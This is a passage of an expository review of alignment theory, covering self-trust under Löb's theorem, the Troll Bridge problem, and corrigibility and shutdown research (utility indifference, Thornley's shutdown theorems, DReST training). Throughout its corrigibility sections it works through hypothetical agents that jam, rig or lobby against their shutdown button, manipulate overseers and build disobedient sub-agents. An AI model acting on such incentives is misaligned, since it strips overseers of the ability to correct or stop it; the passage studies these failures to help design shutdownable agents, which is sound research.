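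A better requirement resembles the soundness statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", but with high confidence in place of proof. If the reasoner learns that its later self will give a claim a probability above *p*, it should now give the claim a probability of at least about *p*. This is almost right, but the liar paradox returns with the claim "my later self will give this claim a probability below 0.9". If the reasoner learns that the later probability is above 0.9, it knows that the claim is false and should give it a probability near 0. No sensible reasoner, logical inductors included, can meet the requirement for this claim.

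The solution is again to blur the information slightly. Choose a small width δ, and let *w* be 0 if the later probability is at most *p* and 1 if it is at least *p* + δ, rising in a straight line in between. Let *t* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is then:

> E[*t* × *w*] ≳ *p* × E[*w*]

Here E is the reasoner's present expectation, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the reasoner keeps running". Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the reasoner thinks there is an even chance that its later self will be clearly more than 90% confident in the claim, so that E[*w*] is 0.5. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.45 to both the claim being true and its later self being this confident. Dividing 0.45 by 0.5 gives 0.9, so if the reasoner learns that its later self will put the claim above 0.9, it now gives the claim a probability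 of about 0.9 or more. For the liar-like claim, the later probability will be so close to 0.9 that *w* is nearly 0. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, so the theorem requires almost nothing.

This is good evidence for Armstrong's view. A logical inductor can trust its own later reasoning, including conclusions it has not proved, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. Its trust is weaker than the soundness that the dam program needed, because it comes in degrees and fails when the reasoner knows something that its later self does not. But people's trust in themselves is limited in the same way, and we don't usually consider that a fault.

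However, the theorem describes only what happens in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how long this takes are poor. On any particular day, the reasoner's trust could be badly misplaced. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy made the same complaint about an earlier MIRI paper on mathematical probabilities, which guaranteed good behaviour only in the limit. A system could meet that standard while being certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably.

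The theorem also concerns the same algorithm after it has had longer to think, but the faster successor that the dam program would hand over to might have a different design. A logical inductor forms beliefs but makes no decisions, so even perfect trust in its later beliefs would not be enough for it to decide whether to build anything.

### Giving up introspection, or certainty

There are other ways to avoid Löb's theorem. Its proof relies on the fact that whenever *T* proves a statement, *T* also proves that the statement is provable in *T*. The corresponding condition for beliefs is *positive introspection*: an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the logics philosophers and game theorists normally use for knowledge and belief include or imply this condition.

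The standard logic of belief, for example, also assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction and that it believes every theorem of the logic. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", which is a theorem because the first assumption rules out its "if" clause. If the agent's language allows self-reference, Löb's theorem then implies that the agent believes the contradiction, contrary to the first assumption.

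Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection. In one of his two replacement logics, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim. This condition is weak enough that Löb's theorem no longer follows. The logic seems to describe people fairly well, since they often fail to notice what they believe. But a proof-based agent can't avoid the theorem this way, because anything that can check proofs can also confirm that it has a proof.

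Knowledge also leads to a contradiction in these logics if an agent can refer to itself. Ahrenbach keeps the assumptions that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. If the agent knew the sentence "I do not know this sentence", the sentence would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. But this is what the sentence states, so we have proved the sentence, and the agent must know it because it knows every theorem. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It does not use positive introspection, so dropping that condition blocks Löb's theorem but not the paradox.

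The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has worked on *heuristic estimators*, procedures that take a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it and return a best guess. The centre has remarked that Löb's theorem does not seem to affect these estimators. This is plausible because a new argument can always change a guess but cannot overturn a valid proof. However, the claim has not been proved, and heuristic estimators, like logical inductors, do not choose actions.

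### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem causes trouble again when an agent has to choose actions. In the Troll Bridge problem, which Demski wrote up and credits to Sam Eisenstat, an agent comes to a solid bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses while the agent's theory *T* is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and crossing as the bridge collapses −10. *T* is in fact consistent, so the bridge is safe.

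In a simple version, the agent crosses only if *T* proves "if I cross, I get 10". Let *C* be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The argument takes place inside *T*:

1. Suppose that *T* proves *C* and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing is worth 10.
3. *T* can check the agent's computation, so *T* also proves that the agent crosses.
4. *T* therefore proves that the agent gets both 10 and −10, so *T* is inconsistent.
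5. So the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

This means that *T* proves "if *T* proves *C*, then *C*". By Löb's theorem, *T* proves *C*, and the agent stays where it is.

We should expect the agent to have no proof that the bridge is safe, since it would first have to prove that *T* is consistent. It is much stranger that the agent can prove that crossing would be a disaster. The proof is valid because, in arithmetic, "if *A*, then *B*" is true whenever *A* is false. The agent never crosses, so every claim about what happens if it crosses is true, including the claim that it gets 10, though the agent can't prove that claim.

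The argument also applies to some probabilistic agents. Suppose an agent is certain of whatever *T* proves and normally picks the action with the higher expected value, conditional on taking that action. Occasionally it tries the other action at random, as many learning systems do to find out what each action leads to. This time the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses when it expects to do better by staying. If *T* proves *C*, the agent expects −10 from crossing. If it crosses anyway, it acts against its own estimate, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. Once again *C* follows from the assumption that *T* proves *C*, so by Löb's theorem *T* proves *C*. The agent therefore crosses only when it experiments, and each time it gets the −10 it expected.

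A logical inductor only approaches certainty about theorems, so the argument would need more care for an agent that relied on one. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* had already listed as an open question whether logical inductors have good beliefs about *counterpossibilities*, meaning what would follow if something provably false were true. An agent that can prove it will not cross has to answer such a question to decide whether crossing would be better. The agent that took $5 instead of a gamble worth $9 had a similar difficulty.

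A reasonable objection is that the agent at the bridge is using the wrong kind of "if". Crossing a bridge doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent, and an agent that held the consistency of *T* fixed while comparing its options would cross. This diagnosis seems right, but fixing the agent requires a general account of which mathematical facts to hold fixed when considering a different choice, and theorists have not agreed on one.

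Trolls of this kind are rare, and an agent that failed here could do well almost everywhere else. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system could have such flaws. He defines an Achilles heel as a lasting weakness that designers or training could introduce, and that causes bad decisions in unusual situations but does little harm in ordinary ones. Failure on Troll Bridge fits this definition well. It is a reason to worry about an opponent who knows how the agent reasons, but little reason to expect trouble in everyday use.

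### The argument over relevance

Within months of the 2013 draft, people were disputing whether any of this matters for real AI. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning and program verification, thought MIRI had oversold the result. He argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough without solving Löb's problem, and saw no reason AI systems should be different. He also pointed out that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do this for every program. An AI could do the same by proposing only changes that are easy to verify.

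Christiano agreed that MIRI had exaggerated the importance of his result, but he thought Steinhardt was missing that no formal framework could yet capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People reason this way all the time, which suggests that such a framework exists but doesn't show what it looks like.

Benja Fallenstein objected that verifying each change separately would not be enough. The designers of a self-improving AI cannot examine its millionth descendant, which will use principles they don't understand. They have to argue that this descendant is safe because every AI before it, back to the first, builds only safe successors. The first AI needs to reason in the same way about its own descendants, but Löb's theorem blocks this reasoning.

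Fallenstein did not think ordinary human reasoning runs into the obstacle. Fallenstein worried that ordinary reasoning is not reliable enough to approve billions of changes to oneself, and that formal proof was the only known method that might be. Steinhardt accepted, with some hedging, that this was the main disagreement. He thought there was probably a way of reasoning close enough to human thought to escape Löb's theorem and reliable enough for safe self-modification. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely.

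Christiano later came closer to Steinhardt's side. His essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the wiki Arbital, treats the value of a successor as one more thing to estimate. An AI that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do could estimate how well things would go if it built a successor, just as it could for a new power station. Its estimate would not be predictably too high or too low, so it would give the successor the right weight. It doesn't need a general principle that its successor's beliefs are true. People have no such principle about themselves either, and trust their own judgment as far as experience has shown it to be reliable.

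In the essay, Christiano also questions the figure of a billion rewrites in Yudkowsky's argument for proof. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13, and by then the system is so much better at designing AI that the earlier work is obsolete. He therefore thinks the relevant number of changes is closer to tens than billions. With so few changes, the old system can watch the new one at work before handing over to it. If this turns out to need very high confidence, an AI with human-level reasoning could work on the problem as well as we could.

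This is a strong reply to the claim that only proof is enough. But it assumes an AI that shares our values and makes estimates as good as ours, including estimates about agents that may be cleverer than itself. Someone who worries about self-trust may doubt that we will know when we have built such an AI. Watching a successor also works less well if it has a reason to behave differently when watched. Christiano recognizes this danger, but thinks it is much easier to avoid errors that subtly change a system's goal while leaving it working almost exactly as intended than to avoid errors in general.

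In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers whether the obstacle was real and important. One of its technical advisers was sceptical and agreed with Christiano. The adviser thought there was a gap in our understanding of how to apply proof to self-modifying systems, but that probabilistic reasoners with the kind of evidence people have about their own reliability would probably not face the problem.

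Soares agreed with most of this. He too expected principled probabilistic reasoning to avoid the difficulty, and said MIRI's forthcoming paper on logical induction was an attempt to make that intuition precise. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

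Another reviewer doubted that the obstacle mattered for AI systems that rely on heuristics. Soares replied that heuristics probably fail if they approximate something that would not work, and that self-referential arguments like Löb's are not specific to systems based on logic. But a heuristic reasoner might be approximating a logical inductor, which trusts its later beliefs, and in that case Soares's argument becomes a reason for optimism.

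MIRI's own researchers have since confirmed the sceptics' main prediction. A reasoner that uses probabilities can trust its later beliefs, so the Löbian obstacle, as an obstacle to belief, was an artifact of requiring proof. But Soares was right that self-reference causes trouble outside logic. The obvious probabilistic version of self-trust is false, and getting a theorem required a carefully blurred version. Troll Bridge also supports him, because in that problem a Löbian argument misleads an agent that uses probabilities.

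For an agent that must act, the difficulty seems to have moved. The dam program could not show that its successor's conclusions were true, while the agent at the bridge cannot work out what would happen if it did something it expects not to do. Neither side has proved that a probabilistic agent will make good decisions about building its successor, and Demski was still working on trust between agents and their successors in 2025.

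## Utility indifference and how it fails to make shutdown safe

An agent can reason well and still have the wrong goal, because its designers made a mistake when they wrote the goal down. They will then want to switch the agent off, but an agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to stop them, since it can nearly always achieve more of its goal by staying on. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed removing this reason by compensating the agent with exactly as much utility as it would lose by being shut down. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, this was the first technical proposal for any part of *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to cooperate with correction and shutdown by its developers. The resulting agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, but it behaves strangely beforehand.

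### Five requirements for an off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. Its programmers have a *normal* utility function *N*, their possibly mistaken attempt to say what they want, and a *shutdown* utility function *S*, which favours shutting down. They need to combine these into a single function *U* that meets five desiderata:

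1. *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. *U* gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. *U* gives it a reason to build successors and sub-agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes *N*.

Soares and colleagues did not want to make shutdown safe by penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover, and the researchers thought it unwise to run such a search even if we expect it to fail.

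The obvious combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if someone does. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 30%. The agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1, it expects 9, so it disables the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 makes matters worse, because the agent then expects 13 if it does nothing and 20 if it makes sure of a press, so it may do something alarming to get its programmers to switch it off.

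Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a similar agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until the public turns against petrol cars and presses a button. After that, the reward for each petrol car is −2. In any turn, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the difference to lobby. It lobbies to delay the button press, and with enough influence it prevents the press for all 25 turns of the factory's life. When Holtman raised the post-press reward for each electric car to exactly 2, the agent stopped lobbying. At 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier button press.

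Pressing the shutdown button and leaving it unpressed have to be worth the same to the agent. Programmers usually can't set the right payoff for shutdown in advance, because it depends on how well things are going for the agent. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

### Armstrong's compensation

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. But an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to do this.

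To produce this indifference, let *X* be the event that sets off the explosives, and group together all the possible worlds with the same history up to *X*. Within a group, let *U*(*E*₁) be the expected utility if *X* happens, and *U*(*E*₀) the expected utility if it doesn't. In worlds where *X* doesn't happen, the AI's utility *u* stays as it was. Where *X* happens, Armstrong replaces it with:

> *v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

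If the AI expects a utility of 10 without an explosion and 1 with one, the correction adds 9 to the explosion case, so the AI expects 10 either way. The programmers don't have to understand *u* to do this, which is much of the method's appeal.

Armstrong preferred *X* to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't change. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a button, which people press for their own reasons and perhaps in response to the agent's first action, *a*. In their version, *U* equals *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if someone does, where:

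> *f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing its work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after the button press the agent does best by maximizing *S*. It therefore shuts down, which satisfies the first desideratum.

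To see how the agent chooses its first action, let *p* be the probability of a press after *a*. Then:

> E[*U*; *a*] = (1 − *p*) × E[*N* | no press; *a*] + *p* × (E[*S* | press; *a*] + *f*(*a*))

Substituting the formula for *f*(*a*) cancels the two *S* terms and leaves E[*N* | no press; *a*] in the last bracket as well. The two parts are now equal, so *p* drops out:

> E[*U*; *a*] = E[*N* | no press; *a*]

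The value of an action is its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. The agent will not give up any of this value to make a press more or less likely. This seems to satisfy the second and third desiderata, but the agent also plans as though a press could not happen.

### Rigging the button

Suppose the agent is about to run a test with equal chances of a good or bad result. A good result has a normal utility of 10 and a bad one 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, a press is unrelated to the result, and the formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But the agent could wire the button so that a bad result presses it. No press would then mean the result was good, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10, and the agent rigs the button.

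The test still goes badly half the time, but the agent then shuts down and receives compensation as if the test had gone well. Soares and colleagues describe this with a harmless-sounding example involving a coin and a tiny mechanical arm, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that people press the button for it. Arbital notes that similar reasoning would lead an agent to buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses.

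An unpressed button is evidence of a good result here but doesn't cause one, so Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. After a bad result, the compensation should equal what the agent would have got if something had stopped the button from working and the result had still been bad. You can't calculate this amount with ordinary conditional probability, because once the agent has rigged the button, a bad result never occurs without a press.

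A *causal counterfactual* can supply it. Write do(no press) for an outside intervention that holds the button up without changing anything that happened earlier, and calculate the compensation separately for each result *r*:

> *f*(*a*, *r*) = E[*N* | do(no press); *a*, *r*] − E[*S* | press; *a*, *r*]

If something had prevented the press after a bad result, the normal utility would have been 0, so the agent now gets 0. Rigging the button is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as leaving it alone, and slightly less if the wiring itself reduces utility. More generally, if the compensation accounts for everything that affects both the press and *N*, the value of an action *a* becomes E[*N* | do(no press); *a*].

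Designers can imitate such an intervention with a rare random event that the agent can't influence. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a concert robot that hands out wristbands to adults and later earns a reward for selling drinks to people wearing them. The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. But a human also checks the ID of a random 1% of the audience. If the reward for drinks counts only sales to those people, and depends on whether their ID was valid, extra wristbands no longer increase the robot's reward. The robot doesn't know in advance who will be checked, so it gives wristbands only to adults.

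### A contract no sensible agent would sign

Suppose someone offers the agent a contract that pays 1 if nobody presses the button and costs 1,000 if someone does. If a press is as likely as not, the contract loses 499.5 on average. But the agent values the contract at 1, its payout without a press, because the compensation after a press cancels the loss of 1,000 and adds the 1 that the agent missed. The agent therefore signs, and would do so however large the loss or likely the press. The compensation exists only in the agent's utility function, so someone else has to cover the 1,000.

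Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes the problem of bad bets. Taylor's design gives the normal utility function *N* and the shutdown utility function *S* fixed weights, say half each, and evaluates *N* with the button held up and *S* with the button forced down. The agent has no reason to touch the button, because doing so changes neither case. But it bets as though the chance of a press were always 50%. If a press is really 99% likely, the agent will accept a bet that pays 2 without a press and costs 1 with one, even if both utility functions count the money. It values the bet at 0.5, but the bet loses 0.97 on average.

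Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the same behaviour as a tool, which they call *effective disbelief*. If an agent's reward is constant whenever some event happens, the agent will bet against that event at any odds, as if it were certain the event won't happen. This can be useful if the designers want an agent to ignore a possibility, but it is much less useful if that possibility is that they will need to switch the agent off.

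### Why the agent neglects its button and its successors

In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that the project has a normal utility of 100, and that making the machines respond to the shutdown button would reduce this by 0.01. If the machines don't respond, they keep running when the button is pressed, which has a utility of −1,000,000 under *S*. If they do respond, the shutdown has a utility of 0 under *S*.

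With safe machines, the correction is 99.99 − 0, and the agent gets 99.99 after a press. With unsafe machines, the correction is 100 + 1,000,000, and the agent gets −1,000,000 + 1,000,100 = 100. It therefore chooses the unsafe machines to save 0.01. Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of *S*, which gives the agent more compensation the worse a shutdown would go. The causal counterfactual doesn't help, because whether the machines obey the button doesn't depend on whether the agent has rigged it.

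*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. You divide $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin flip determines which you keep, but the attendant first tops up the blue box to match the red. You would put everything in the red box. Similarly, an agent that coordinates a fleet of drones won't use any resources to make sure they land safely after a shutdown, because it gets full compensation even if they fall out of the sky.

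Likewise, the agent won't spend resources to repair a worn cable on its own button if the cable matters only after a press. It also won't spend resources to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code. Armstrong had expected a self-improving AI to keep the indifference correction unless it had some special reason to drop it, though he warned that this wasn't automatic. The 2015 result shows that the agent has reason enough to drop the shutdown behaviour if keeping it uses any resources, however few.

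Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a cruder version of utility indifference that gives the agent whatever it expects to receive once it reaches the point where people can press the button. Such an agent can still have a reason to avoid that point or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

### Where the failures come from

The bad contract and the unsafe machines both follow from compensation within a single utility function. In both cases the harm comes after a press, and exact compensation gives the agent the same total utility whatever happens then. A better *S* would not help, because the correction subtracts it again. Rigging comes only from calculating the compensation with a conditional expectation. A different formula serves the same purpose without allowing rigging, so rigging is an artifact.

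Other failures involve things that neither the utility function nor the desiderata mention. Taylor describes people who try the button, find that it doesn't work, and resort to bombs to stop the agent. An agent that plans for worlds where something keeps the button from being pressed has a reason to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating them beforehand. Taylor attributes this to the strange beliefs that the counterfactual gives the agent. But the second desideratum covers only the button, so an agent could satisfy it and still remove every other means of stopping it.

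The informal definition in *Corrigibility* is broader than the five desiderata. It requires an agent to avoid deceiving its programmers about anything, and to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. The desiderata cover deception only when it affects whether the shutdown button is pressed, and they don't mention repairs. The worn cable goes unrepaired because nobody asked for the repair, and because the compensation would have cancelled any reward for it that the programmers put in *S*.

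If this division is right, we should expect an agent designed to give shutdown some weight of its own to preserve shutdown behavior in its successors. We should also expect it to manipulate people when doing so serves its goals for some reason other than its effect on the button. Later work mostly supports these predictions, with one complication.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong asked whether people could repeatedly interrupt a reinforcement learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. The answer depends on a detail of the learning rule. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short aisle, worth 10 if it finishes its job, or a long one worth 7. Staff stop it on half its trips through the short aisle, and on those trips it earns nothing.

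*Q-learning*, a standard method, values a situation by the best action available in it. The robot can still earn 10 in the short aisle by carrying on, so its estimate stays at 10 and it keeps using that aisle. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, including any that people force on it. The robot's estimate then settles around 5, and it learns to take the long way round. To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong update Sarsa as if the robot had carried on with its best action.

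The Q-learner ignores interruptions for much the same reason as the compensated agent. It values the future as if it will always be free to take the best action. This does no harm in Orseau and Armstrong's setting because their agents can't modify themselves, and the study didn't test whether an agent would preserve its off switch. According to Arbital, the result depends on a kind of blindness in these learning methods, which a more general intelligence would probably lack. An agent that understood what an interruption was could predict the lost reward without ever being interrupted.

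### Holtman's agents

Holtman claims to have constructed agents that meet all five of the 2015 desiderata and a sixth of his own. They earn a reward at every step, whereas the 2015 agent receives one score for its whole history, and they calculate the balancing amount themselves when someone presses the button. Holtman offers a proof that the design works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the safety features, and that the agents have a reason to protect the most important parts of their own corrigibility layer.

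This makes it harder to sort real difficulties from artifacts, because it suggests that compensation need not make an agent neglect its shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues had already said that an agent using Armstrong's own version, published in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015), avoids this failure but still makes bad bets. The neglect may therefore come from how their formula calculates and applies the compensation, while the bad bets look harder to remove.

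In a later version of his paper, Holtman reports that one of his 2020 papers describes an agent that provably satisfies every desideratum but is still less corrigible than we would like, which is clear evidence that the list of desiderata is incomplete. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents an indifference-based design as one safety layer among several. The design lets people keep correcting an agent's utility function and suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate this process, but Holtman does not claim that it removes every danger from human error.

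### What indifference secures

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify three properties that people need from an agent they can switch off. The agent is *obedient* if it and any sub-agents shut down on request. It *ensures vigilance* if its behaviour leaves people able to recognize when they should request shutdown, so that they do request it whenever, as far as they can tell, letting the agent continue would be worse. It is *cautious* if shutting it down would do no harm on average, which prevents it from making itself indispensable. An agent with all three properties is, on average, at least as good for people as having no agent running.

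Carey and Everitt prove that Armstrong-style indifference secures a weak form of this, in which the agent obeys every request that actually occurs. But the proof needs three strong assumptions: that an agent planning as if no request will come already leaves people vigilant, that nothing it does in the meantime destroys its ability to shut down, and that shutting down is harmless whatever the agent does. The second assumption rules out the building site.

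They also examine Taylor's design, which they call *causal indifference*. Because the agent still gives some weight to *S*, the agent on the building site would accept a loss of 0.01 to avoid a loss of 1,000,000. The proof therefore no longer has to assume that every attractive first action leaves shutdown possible. Instead, it assumes that some obedient course of action exists, which the agent will look for. The agent then meets the full definition of obedience, although the proof still assumes that the agent is cautious and that people remain vigilant.

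The assumption about vigilance can easily fail. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent on or off, and manipulation can keep them from asking for a shutdown they want. The manipulation also earns the agent a little extra normal reward. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction they receive. This leaves the person with an average utility of −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Neither agent manipulates to avoid shutdown, because indifference removes that motive. But indifference can't stop an agent from deceiving people for some other reason and impairing their judgment as a side effect.

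This is the pattern the sorting predicted. Giving *S* its own weight protects successors, but the manipulation remains because the utility function doesn't mention it. Holtman's proof fits the pattern less easily. Carey and Everitt group his paper with the other indifference methods and say that agents of this kind need not avoid building disobedient sub-agents. However, they cite only the 2015 paper for that claim and don't discuss his proof.

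Carey and Everitt then try to add the missing requirements directly, with an algorithm that maximizes the agent's reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. If any course of action satisfies all three, the algorithm is guaranteed to choose one that does. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is actually good for people, so applying the algorithm exactly would require their true utility function. This replaces the problem of making an agent indifferent to its button with the problem of describing human values. Designers who had that utility function could tell the agent to maximize it and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user or favouring actions that are easy to reverse.

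## The shutdown theorems and the assumptions they rest on

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) argues that the trouble isn't limited to utility indifference, which is only one design. He looks for an agent that meets the 2015 desiderata, except the one about successors. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The proofs don't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, so they cover more designs than the 2015 results did.

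### Ten, ten and eleven

Suppose a program transcribes old parish registers, and its owners may shut it down tonight or let it run until Friday. Its designers have made each outcome worth 10 to the program, so it has no reason to touch its shutdown button. Then another box of registers arrives, and running until Friday becomes worth 11.

If the program is competent, it prefers a week worth 11 to a week worth 10. It was indifferent between the week worth 10 and shutting down tonight, so it prefers the week worth 11 to shutting down and now gains by jamming the button, just as an agent with no compensation does. If some registers went missing instead and the week was worth only 9, it would have a reason to get itself shut down.

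The program could stay neutral about the button only if it were also indifferent between shutting down and the week worth 11. But then it would be indifferent between the weeks worth 10 and 11, and would have no reason to open the new box. A program that stayed neutral through every change of this kind would have no preferences about its work.

Armstrong's compensation avoids the argument by raising the value of shutting down to 11 when continuing to run is worth 11. The value the program assigns to shutting down then depends on what else it could have done, which is why it makes such bad bets.

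### The three theorems

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Its choice changes only the chance of a press. What happens after a press, or if nobody presses, stays the same. According to his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one, if it meets six conditions:

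1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about everything else that happens.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it is indifferent between.
5. If it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
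6. It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a larger chance of *X* and a smaller chance of *Y*.

The proof formalizes what the transcription program did. Jamming the button moves probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it prefers, and changes nothing else it cares about.

An agent with no preference about its button would escape this theorem, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. In Thornley's example, an agent has either a short run or a long one and discovers between 0 and 5 facts in it, so there are 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Among runs of the same length, the agent prefers more facts. If it were indifferent between one short run and two different long runs, it would also have to be indifferent between those long runs, which it isn't. So it can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run.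 The agent therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it prefers one run to the other.

According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which seems a low standard for a useful agent. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow morning and spending tomorrow discovering nothing. Then it will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and discover the 101. Designers could train a less patient agent, but it would also be worse at any task that takes time.

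Thornley regards the theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. He therefore asks whether a useful agent could violate each condition and whether doing so would help. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless, and one that didn't want better chances of getting what it prefers would hardly be acting sensibly. In 2024 he found no condition that clearly passed both tests, but he was already exploring agents with incomplete preferences.

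### Giving up complete preferences

Suppose the transcription program has a preferential gap between shutting down tonight and running until Friday. When the new box raises the value of the week from 10 to 11, the gap remains, so the program still has no reason to jam the button. But it can prefer a week worth 11 to a week worth 10, so it opens the box. The argument in the last example fails here because it depends on a small improvement breaking a tie.

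*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this into a rule called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in a run. Under POST, an agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length.

In practice, an agent chooses actions that make some lengths more likely than others, so it also needs preferences between gambles. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that an agent with these preferences will plausibly not spend resources to change how long it runs. Suppose that jamming the button lowers the agent's payoff from 10 to 9 if the button is pressed anyway, and from 11 to 10 if it isn't. Jamming is worse at either length, so an agent that compares only runs of the same length will leave the button alone.

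The traditional objection to incomplete preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although they leave it worse off. The program starts with a week worth 11. It has a gap between this week and shutting down, so it may trade the week for shutting down. It also has a gap between shutting down and a week worth 10, so it may then trade shutting down for that week. It ends up with 10 instead of 11, and whoever arranged the trades can keep the difference.

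Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the program doesn't have to accept both swaps. It can remember what it has turned down and refuse anything worse. If it has given up a week worth 11, it will refuse a week worth 10 and stay with the shutdown. This defeats the pump, but it makes the program's choices depend on its past, which could matter for a shutdown button. A program that had passed up a shutdown worth 10 would refuse one worth 9. The reply shows that incomplete preferences needn't be foolish, but designers would still have to check that the program's memory doesn't bring back a preference about shutdown.

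Training experiments give some evidence on whether real systems can acquire such preferences. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used a reward called DReST, which penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. To keep its reward high, the agent has to vary the length at random and do well at whichever length it gets. Some of the agents collected coins on a small grid, where they could lengthen the game by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown.

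The researchers measured how evenly an agent chose between lengths with a formula from information theory:

> Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

Here Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*, and the sum covers every available length. With two lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

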